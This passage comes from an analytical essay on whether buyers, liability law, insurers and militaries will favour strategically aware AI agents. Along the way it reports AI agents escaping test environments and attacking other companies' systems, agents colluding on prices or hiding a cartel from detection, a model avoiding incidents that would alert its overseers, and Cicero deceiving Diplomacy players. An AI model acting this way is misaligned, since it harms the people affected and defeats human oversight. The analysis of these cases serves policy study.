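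The study has a narrow sample. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, many survey respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks, and companies whose agents had failed completely were unlikely to take part. The study also describes 2025, when the best agent completed one in forty projects in the Remote Labor Index. The same survey today might well find longer limits.

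### What users allow after some practice

More recent evidence shows individual programmers supervising agents less closely. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

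Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users stepped in when something looked unusual. They seem to have replaced routine approval with monitoring, letting the agent work and stopping it when it goes wrong.

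Some of this change may have little to do with trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that users may simply be changing the default setting to suit their preference for a more independent agent as they get to know the product. People who dislike the agent also stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions were probably more trusting than average to begin with. Anthropic concludes that users allow its models less freedom than the models can handle, but it sells those models and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

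Later figures suggest that much of the remaining supervision was a formality. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything.

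A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people were checking them. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people with a real database at risk might be more careful. Still, this kind of supervision could give a firm very little protection.

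People are much more demanding when they review a plan than when they review a single command. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan is easier to assess because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. If other customers behave similarly, supervision will move from individual actions to plans, and each approval will cover more work.

Agents are starting to produce more work than employees have time to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled. Staff have instead begun building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is an extreme case,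 but any firm that gives agents more work will also run out of reading time unless it reads less of the output or hires more people.

### The OpenClaw craze

OpenClaw shows how much freedom some people will give an agent when nobody makes them wait. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the free, open-source agent in late 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands. It spread very quickly in early 2026, although security researchers warned that a malicious email or web page could make it leak private data.

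Wired reported in February 2026 that Meta and several smaller technology companies had told staff to keep OpenClaw off work computers. One of those companies, the software company Valere, soon let its researchers try OpenClaw on an old computer to see whether they could make the agent safe.

The enthusiasts and the employers were judging the same software, but they faced different risks. A hobbyist who gives an agent full access to a home computer mainly risks personal files. An employee who does the same at work gets most of the convenience, while the company and its customers bear most of the risk, so s in the buyer's comparison is lower for the employee than for the company. Individual enthusiasm for independent agents is therefore a poor guide to what companies will permit.

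### Mistakes, trust and the feeling of control

People may also limit agents more than the error rates justify, because they seem to forgive human errors more easily than a machine's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to choose whether a statistical model or a person would make forecasts on which their pay depended. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

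In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that far more participants chose to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its forecasts, and that they made better forecasts as a result. Participants who could change a forecast only slightly were about as willing to use the model as those who could change it a lot.

Later experiments have narrowed the finding. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found no general preference for human advisers, but people who had seen both humans and the algorithm make mistakes relied less on the algorithm. This difference disappeared when people saw that the algorithm could learn. A bad first experience can therefore put customers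 off an agent, but visible improvement may win them back.

If these results carry over to agents, customers' demand for control may be sincere but easy to satisfy. An approval button could reassure a manager who almost never uses it to refuse anything. A developer could then meet the demand without limiting the agent much, and sales of agents with such buttons would be weak evidence of how independent the agents were in practice.

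*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a Stanford University survey that asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much human involvement they wanted in their tasks. The scale ran from one, where the AI does everything, to five, where the task depends entirely on the person. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 45 per cent of occupations. Workers often wanted more involvement than AI experts thought necessary, though they also welcomed automation for almost half of the tasks.

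The survey measured what workers wanted, but their employers usually choose the software. An accountant may value working in partnership with an agent, while the firm regards that arrangement as an unnecessary expense. The workers also answered in early 2025, when few could have had much experience with capable agents. The programmers who switched off Claude Code's permission requests show how far such preferences can change with use.

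### Slow organisations and fast habits

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. For example, a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, however fast an AI discovers it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading agents had written.

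Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had argued in 2025 that safety concerns slow adoption where errors are serious. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed most cases in real hospitals. An institution that has experienced such a failure has good reason to demand years of evidence before letting another system act alone.

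Anthropic's figures support the opposite expectation, that people relax their supervision within months. It also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. A developer can speed up this shift towards independence without waiting for its customers to reorganise. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, so many users gained a more independent agent without asking for one. Large companies initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

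Both expectations may be right about different kinds of work. Programming suits independent agents unusually well, because tests catch many errors within minutes and a programmer can usually restore the previous version. A hospital can't undo a missed diagnosis, and a firm can't undo a failed hostile takeover bid. Even if the bid succeeds, the firm may not know for years whether it was wise. Companies will therefore probably keep people in charge of strategic decisions long after they stop reading every line of code, even though an understanding of rivals and power is most useful for those decisions.

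### Limited freedom with full understanding

The companies that Pan and colleagues studied tightly limited their agents but built them on very capable models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the strongest available from Anthropic and OpenAI. They tested the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best, because the running costs were negligible next to the salaries of doctors and senior engineers. The three teams that used open models said they did so to save money on very large volumes of work or because regulations stopped them from sharing data, and none said it was because a closed model understood too much.

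Some teams kept an older model because a newer one would have broken their workflow. This preference for predictability could slow sales of more strategically aware models. But it doesn't give teams a reason to choose a model that lacks an understanding of power, since they can be just as familiar with the behaviour of an old model that has one.

The other evidence is also about freedom. OpenClaw alarmed employers because it could access company accounts and run commands. Participants in the algorithm experiments wanted to change a forecast, and workers in the Stanford survey wanted to stay involved in their tasks. To measure demand for limited understanding, researchers would have to offer buyers two agents with the same permissions, price and error rate but different knowledge of institutions and power. Until somebody does this, the popularity of closely supervised agents is not evidence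 that narrowed models would sell.

Limits on an agent's freedom may even help sell strategically aware systems. In the supermarket example, a chain that had to bear all the expected harm would refuse the strategic agent.

Now suppose a manager approves every large contract. The cost of supervision rises from $30,000 to $45,000 and delays reduce the saving from $100,000 to $90,000, but the chance of a $20 million disaster falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the expected harm is $20,000. Adding the $20,000 for licensing and running the agent brings the total cost to $85,000, which is $5,000 less than the saving. The chain therefore buys an agent it would otherwise have rejected, and the agent still understands power as well as it did before. If the manager later starts approving 97 per cent of contracts without reading them, most of the danger returns, but the chain already depends on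 the agent.

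## Does legal liability push firms toward narrower systems?

When an agent that nobody is really checking causes a disaster, the supermarket chain's loss depends on how much of the damage the law makes it pay. That share is s in the buyer's comparison. In the opening example, the strategic agent saves $100,000 a year, costs $50,000 to license, run and supervise, and carries $200,000 of expected harm, so the purchase stops paying once s exceeds

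(V − C − M) / L = 50,000 / 200,000 = 0.25

The disaster in the example would cost $20 million, so the chain should choose the narrowed agent if it expects to bear more than $5 million of that cost.

A victim's loss becomes the firm's loss only if the law covers that kind of loss, the victim can prove the case, and the firm has the money. Let H be the total harm, c the share of it that the law covers, t the chance that the victims bring a claim and win, and A the most the firm can pay. Then, roughly,

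s = t × min(cH, A) / H

Suppose the law covers 80 per cent of the harm and the chain is rich enough to pay. If victims win half the time, s is 0.4 and the chain buys the narrowed agent. If they win a quarter of the time, s is 0.2 and it buys the strategic one.

The developer may bear a share too. Suppose it and the chain each expect to pay 15 per cent of the harm. The chain's share is below the threshold, but the developer has to add $30,000 to its price to cover its own, so the chain spends $110,000 on an agent that saves it $100,000. If both companies understand the risk, how their contract divides the liability therefore matters little compared with how much of the harm they can leave with other people.

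### What counts as carelessness

Most claims for accidental harm depend on negligence. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill. American courts and scholars often explain ordinary care with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

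By that test, the chain takes reasonable care if it keeps the strategic agent and has a manager approve every large contract, and it owes nothing for the disasters that still happen. In the earlier example, the manager's approval cost $25,000 in extra supervision and delay, and prevented $180,000 of the $200,000 in expected harm. With the manager in place, switching to the narrowed agent would cost a further $25,000 and prevent only the remaining $20,000. Without the manager, keeping the strategic agent would be careless, because giving it up would cost $50,000 and prevent the full $200,000.

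Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. The chain would also have to count the last $20,000, but it would still be $5,000 better off with the strategic agent. With these figures, either kind of liability would lead the chain to hire a manager but not to buy a narrowed system.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provision comes from AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. Foreseeability could decide many cases about strategic agents, because buyers value these agents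 partly for finding plans that the buyers wouldn't have thought of.

Air Canada had already tried something close to the autonomy defence. Its chatbot gave a man wrong information about discounted fares while he was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. When he claimed the difference, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the man $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

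The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but few early cases address the question so directly. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own policy, and a system better able to interpret that policy would have spared the airline liability. Much of the liability that firms face today is for errors like this one, which gives them a reason to buy more capable systems.

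### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. A company counts as the manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own brand, or if it substantially modifies another maker's product outside that maker's control and then supplies it.

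The directive makes it easier for victims to win (it raises t):

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
- No contract can limit what the company owes the injured person.

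But the directive covers only some kinds of harm (c is small). Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A family could claim if their AI agent deleted their photographs, but shoppers who paid more for food because purchasing agents formed a cartel could not, because they lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap in banking. In October, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

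A strategic agent is meant to win money and influence for its buyer, so many of the harms it is most likely to cause are financial. The directive may do more to discourage firms from deploying clumsy household robots than ruthless AI negotiators.

The EU Product Liability Directive also gives developers little reason to narrow a system as such. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but not merely because a better product is on the market, so a victim couldn't win just by showing that a narrowed agent would have done the job more safely. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would suit a developer whose model had become strategically aware as an unintended by-product of training, if no existing test could have detected the change. According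 to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from an international law firm, Finland will continue to deny companies this defence, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering.

National parliaments must turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. By Reed Smith's count in August, three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but five days before the deadline Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. Victims generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so the rules will differ between neighbouring countries for a while.

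### The directive that Europe dropped

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of what the first one leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to deal with claims based on fault, where national law decides which losses count. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main provisions: lower standards of proof, a power for courts to request evidence from AI providers, and a presumption, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault caused the harm.

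In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. It formally did so that October (*Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement came soon after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal was already in difficulty.

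The argument over AI liability started again after AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to a phone charger and said everyone would hold the manufacturer liable if one exploded at home. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

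Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development too. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) raises the same problem with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer could try that defense if an unreleased model caused damage. Developers choose how broad a model will be long before they release it, so a rule that takes effect only at release may come too late to influence that choice.

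### Liability for strategic skill

Competition law does protect people who have only lost money, and it applies to things that a strategic agent might be good at. American and European law both forbid rivals from agreeing on prices. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and American victims can sue for three times their loss. If everyone who overpaid in the supermarket example could sue for this, s would be 3t. The strategic agent would then not be worth buying if the chance of having to pay exceeded about 8 per cent.

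Using software to fix prices does not excuse a firm from liability. In 2015 David Topkins, an online poster seller, pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing prices with rivals and using pricing software to carry out the agreement. But the law normally requires an agreement of some kind. Rivals who watch each other's prices and independently keep their own high do nothing illegal. So t is close to zero for programs like those in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which learned to charge high prices without communicating. An agent that emails its competitors to propose a price floor, as some models did in the vending-machine simulations, leaves written evidence of an agreement.

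In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states brought an antitrust suit against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that the software used competing landlords' private data to help them keep rents high. Tenants also sued the landlords, and Greystar, the largest American landlord, agreed to pay $50 million.

In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement that changes what the software can know:

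- It may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not use it to work out local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage has to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents.

RealPage also accepted a monitor, but admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government no fine.

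This is good evidence that liability can produce a narrower system, and that the narrower system can stay on sale. The company gave up information that helped its customers against their tenants. But the settlement restricts particular data and features, and the product never needed strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. A general-purpose agent that understood landlords could follow all of these rules and still work out from public listings which competitors would match a higher rent. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further by restricting shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data, whether private or public, but it still targets agreements and coercion.

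### What insurers changed in 2026

Insurance can cancel much of liability's effect. Suppose the chain would have to pay $8 million of a $20 million disaster, so that s is 0.4. If its policy pays everything above the first $500,000, the chain's own expected cost falls from $80,000 to $5,000 a year, as if s were 0.025. The chain will then buy the strategic agent unless the insurer charges more to cover it. If the insurer excludes AI from the policy, the chain's expected cost goes back up to $80,000 and it chooses the narrowed agent.

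Insurers have started to write such exclusions. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses by default, because they didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

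| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is the source |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed-work cover |

These exclusions do little to favour narrowed systems over strategic ones. Lyons reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based system or model that learns from data and can create content or responses, including text, images or code. That definition covers both a small model that only drafts replies to invoices and an agent that can plan a takeover. A firm can avoid the exclusion by using a non-generative forecasting program or no AI at all, but not by choosing a generative model with less knowledge of power.

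It is unclear how many firms have lost cover. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of affected general liability policies in the thousands. Neither figure is a share of the market. Two days after the September article, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a report that found most insurers still silent about AI, which leaves a firm unsure whether it has cover until it makes a claim.

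Some of the strongest warnings about gaps in AI cover come from people with a financial interest in selling insurance. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports brokers' advice that businesses should check their cover, and brokers earn commission when a client buys more. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) makes the claim in its title, and the article is tagged with the name of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability insurance. The exclusions are real, but "probably" is much stronger than the adoption figures justify.

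Competition among insurers may also limit the exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, expects insurers to quickly adopt some version of them. But she told Jergler that broad exclusions could make a policy harder to sell when every business uses AI. Some insurers may instead cover the risk for an extra premium.

### Agents that act as designed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without direct human instruction. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, says that cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley responded by reviewing their policy wording. Most were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE's head of cyber insurance said the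 company treats AI as amplifying known risks, so a policy still pays if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

An AI agent can do damage without an outsider breaking in. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one of them, move through the company's systems and expose private data. The agent may have had permission to use those systems. Some in the insurance industry are discussing an exclusion for cases in which an agent, acting as designed, makes a costly decision. Another possible exclusion would apply when a single model causes losses at many companies at once.

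An insurance exclusion for losses caused by agents acting as designed would affect strategic systems more than the ISO forms do, because a broad plan gives an agent more chances to make an expensive decision that nobody would call a malfunction. The effect would still depend on what the agent was free to do, so a firm could reduce its exposure by lowering the agent's spending limit without changing what the agent understands.

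Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL also sell specialist cover. According to Claims Journal, it covers models that perform worse than promised, false or misleading outputs, and infringement of intellectual property. The first two are failures of competence. The first would not include a purchasing agent that bought the region's only paper mill and used it to put pressure on rivals, because that agent would have performed better than promised.

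An insurer could in principle charge more for a strategically aware agent, which would give a firm a reason to choose a narrowed one every year, not just after a disaster. But the insurer would have to measure the difference between them, and it has few past claims to learn from. According to Sasha Romanosky, who studies cyber insurance at the research organisation RAND, the AI industry itself is still learning how these systems work and what controls it needs to contain them. An insurer can easily check whether a manager approves contracts above $50,000 or whether the firm keeps logs. It has no comparable way to check how well an agent understands power, so any discounts are likely to reward supervision rather than narrower systems.

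### Staying out of court

A strategically aware agent may also be better at avoiding liability. Suppose a rival's agent proposes that both chains stop bidding for the same cartons. A narrowed agent with no knowledge of competition law might accept, because the offer lowers its costs. An agent that understands regulators would recognise the danger and refuse. If that understanding halves the chance of a disaster to 0.5 per cent, L falls to $100,000 and the purchase is profitable as long as s is below 0.5. A court might even treat a developer as careless for removing knowledge of the law to make its agent less strategic.

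The same understanding could help an agent avoid getting caught. Suppose the agent forms the cartel anyway, but uses public price signals instead of emails, which cuts the victims' chance of winning from one in two to one in ten. If the law covers 80 per cent of the harm, the chain's expected bill falls from $80,000 to $16,000, while the expected harm to everyone stays at $200,000. The chain's accounts would show only that the agent had reduced its legal costs. Stronger penalties would make both skills more valuable, and a firm that judged agents by the number of lawsuits they attracted couldn't tell which skill it was paying for.

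Regulators could help by requiring records of what agents offer and accept, which would make the illegal route harder to hide. This would raise t for the concealing agent but not for the law-abiding one, and it would not lead the chain to prefer an agent that understood less.

### Harm that nobody can collect

A company can't pay out more than it has. If the chain runs its purchasing through a subsidiary with $4 million in assets and no insurance, victims of a $20 million disaster can recover at most $4 million. Unless a court also holds the parent company liable, s cannot exceed 0.2, and the subsidiary will buy the strategic agent however strict the law is. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. It affects very large firms too, since a developer worth $500 billion could pay for at most a twentieth of the damage if its system caused $10 trillion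 of it.

Harm can also be spread too thinly for individual victims to sue. If the $20 million comes from 10 million shoppers who each lose $2, none of them will hire a lawyer. Class actions and competition authorities exist partly for such cases, but somebody has to notice the overcharge first.

Harm may be even harder to trace when many agents work together. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models, and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, each company insists that its AI stayed within its instructions, and nobody recognises the agent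 that approved the change. California's ban on the autonomy defence wouldn't help much, since each defendant could still argue that somebody else's AI caused the harm.

The central danger in Carlsmith's argument combines all three problems. If humanity permanently lost control of AI, no court would be left to award damages, so s is zero for that part of L. Liability can reduce this risk only indirectly, by making firms pay for smaller harms with the same causes.

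### Making firms pay in advance

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil builds on that indirect route. Weil argues for strict liability for the distinctive dangers of advanced AI, and for punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. For example, the subsidiary with $4 million expects to pay 1 per cent of that sum, or $40,000 a year, but the expected harm is $200,000, so $160,000 goes uncollected. If the agent also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a minor incident with the same underlying cause, adding $1.6 million to the damages for each such incident would charge the subsidiary the missing $160,000 a year on average, while it can still pay.

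The rule would raise s to 1 without waiting for a disaster. It could also address awareness more directly than ordinary liability does. If an agent tried to mislead the manager who approves its contracts and caused only $5,000 of damage, a court could treat the attempt as evidence of a much larger danger.

Courts would have trouble setting the figure because they would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that has never happened. A tenfold error in the probability would mean a tenfold error in the damages. American law also usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. An extra $1.6 million on a $5,000 claim would be 320 times the ordinary damages. A legislature could write a new rule that avoids some of these limits. The scheme also fails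 if the most dangerous systems cause no small incidents first, and a system that understands its overseers well would have reasons to avoid causing any.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance, which would stop a firm from avoiding liability by using a subsidiary with no assets. But insurers can't yet price the risk of a costly decision by one agent, so they will not readily cover a catastrophe. Congress dealt with insurers' reluctance to cover nuclear power in 1957 by combining insurance with a limit on total liability. A similar limit for AI would make insurance easier to buy but would lower s for the largest harms.

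Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that employers' usual ways of controlling human agents (rewards, monitoring and the threat of legal action) may not work on AI agents that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. For example, a user might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without saying which methods are acceptable or when the agent should check with the user. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable for them. More visibility would raise t, which would help even if the rules on damages stayed the same.

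Arbel and colleagues propose putting some of the liability on the AI systems themselves. They would create an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and every action on its behalf would carry a digital certificate traceable to its human owners. A court could take money or computing power from an A-corp that broke the law. Because AI managers need those resources to pursue their goals, Arbel and colleagues expect them to obey the law even if they don't care about it. Arbel and colleagues also expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt and the surviving ones to pursue coherent goals.

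The certificate would solve much of the tracing problem, and a legislature could require one without giving AI systems any property. The rest of the plan would increase demand for strategic awareness. A fine deters an AI manager only if the manager understands how losing money and computing power would affect its plans, and that understanding is very close to Carlsmith's test. A narrowed system would not respond to the threat of a fine, and it would probably be among the first to go out of business under this scheme.

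## Do governments want strategic AI, and what would it cost them to do without it?

Armed forces have the clearest need for AI that understands power, because their job is to gain power over opponents who resist. They also have less to fear from lawsuits than a supermarket chain does. In the buyer's comparison, V can be as large as the value of winning a war, and s depends more on voters and allies than on the courts.

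### Advice for commanders

Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the American military, gave Scale AI a contract to build a planning system called Thunderforge. Defense One (2025) reports that the regional commands for the Pacific and Europe would use it for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". Its AI agents play through wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Pacific command planned to try it that June in an annual exercise against a simulated enemy (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

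A customer who orders a strategic assessment is asking for something very close to strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. A military campaign is an attempt to gain control of territory, supplies and people, and it can fail because its planners misjudge what the enemy's allies will do.

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, made this kind of work a priority in its January 2026 AI strategy. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, covers AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The press release for Agent Network's launch in June, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes more modest agents that scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds, but do not select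 or strike targets on their own.

The American military already uses a similar system in war. Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from drones, satellites and other sources on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, explains that AI labels possible targets and ranks the forces that could attack them, and a person then orders the strike. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American combatant command uses it. NATO allies use it too, and the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform in its 2027 budget.

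In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Much of that reduction in staff probably comes from spotting vehicles in images and joining up incompatible databases, which requires no understanding of power. Maven's language models do something closer to strategy. A former Maven official told the journalist Katrina Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible responses. Another official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. These figures measure speed, so they don't show whether a better understanding of the enemy led to better decisions.

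At a thousand strikes a day, or one every 86 seconds, it can be hard to tell advice from action. Many officers share the work, and staff may have prepared some targets long before, but a commander who has to keep up will have little time to question the system's proposals. The programmers who approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests were under much less pressure. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that one Pentagon security official expects it to be nearly impossible to govern all the agents defence offices are now building.

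The Pentagon also buys machines that act with less supervision than planning software, but for now they often have less need to understand power. It requested $13.4 billion in 2026 funding for autonomous weapons and similar systems, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute. A small drone that has lost its radio link may have to act alone, but it mainly needs to recognise a target. Software that plans a campaign has to understand the enemy's allies and supply lines, and a general usually has time to read the plan before anyone carries it out.

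### Strategy without a general model

Strategic work doesn't always require a general-purpose model. In October 2026 US Special Operations Command agreed to pay Smack Technologies, a Texas start-up, up to $7.5 million for a prototype called Omega. Omega generates a campaign's objectives, tactics for achieving them and tasks to carry out those tactics, then revises the plan as the fighting changes. In *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype*, Vincent (2026) reports that Omega relies on many small models for particular military subjects and on older planning algorithms, and that any outside language model has a narrow role.

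Smack's founder, Andy Markoff, gives practical reasons for this design. Small models can run on local computers when communications fail, and the company can retrain one without touching the others. The older algorithms make part of the planning predictable and easier to explain. These are commercial advantages of narrow components, but they have little to do with limiting what the whole system understands. Like Carlsmith's automated chief executive, Omega could plan with a detailed picture of who controls what, even if no single component has it.

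Meta's Cicero, from 2022, came much closer to strategic skill without a broad understanding of the world. It played Diplomacy, a board game set before the First World War in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players bargain in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. One part of Cicero predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model then wrote messages that fitted those plans. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

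Cicero could identify which neighbour needed an ally and predict what a threatened player might accept in return for help, but its planner modelled only the board. It could not have worked out what it would gain from more computing power, so, like AlphaGo, it fails Carlsmith's test. It still deceived other players despite its narrowness. Peter Park and colleagues later documented a game in which Cicero promised to protect England while arranging with Germany to attack it.

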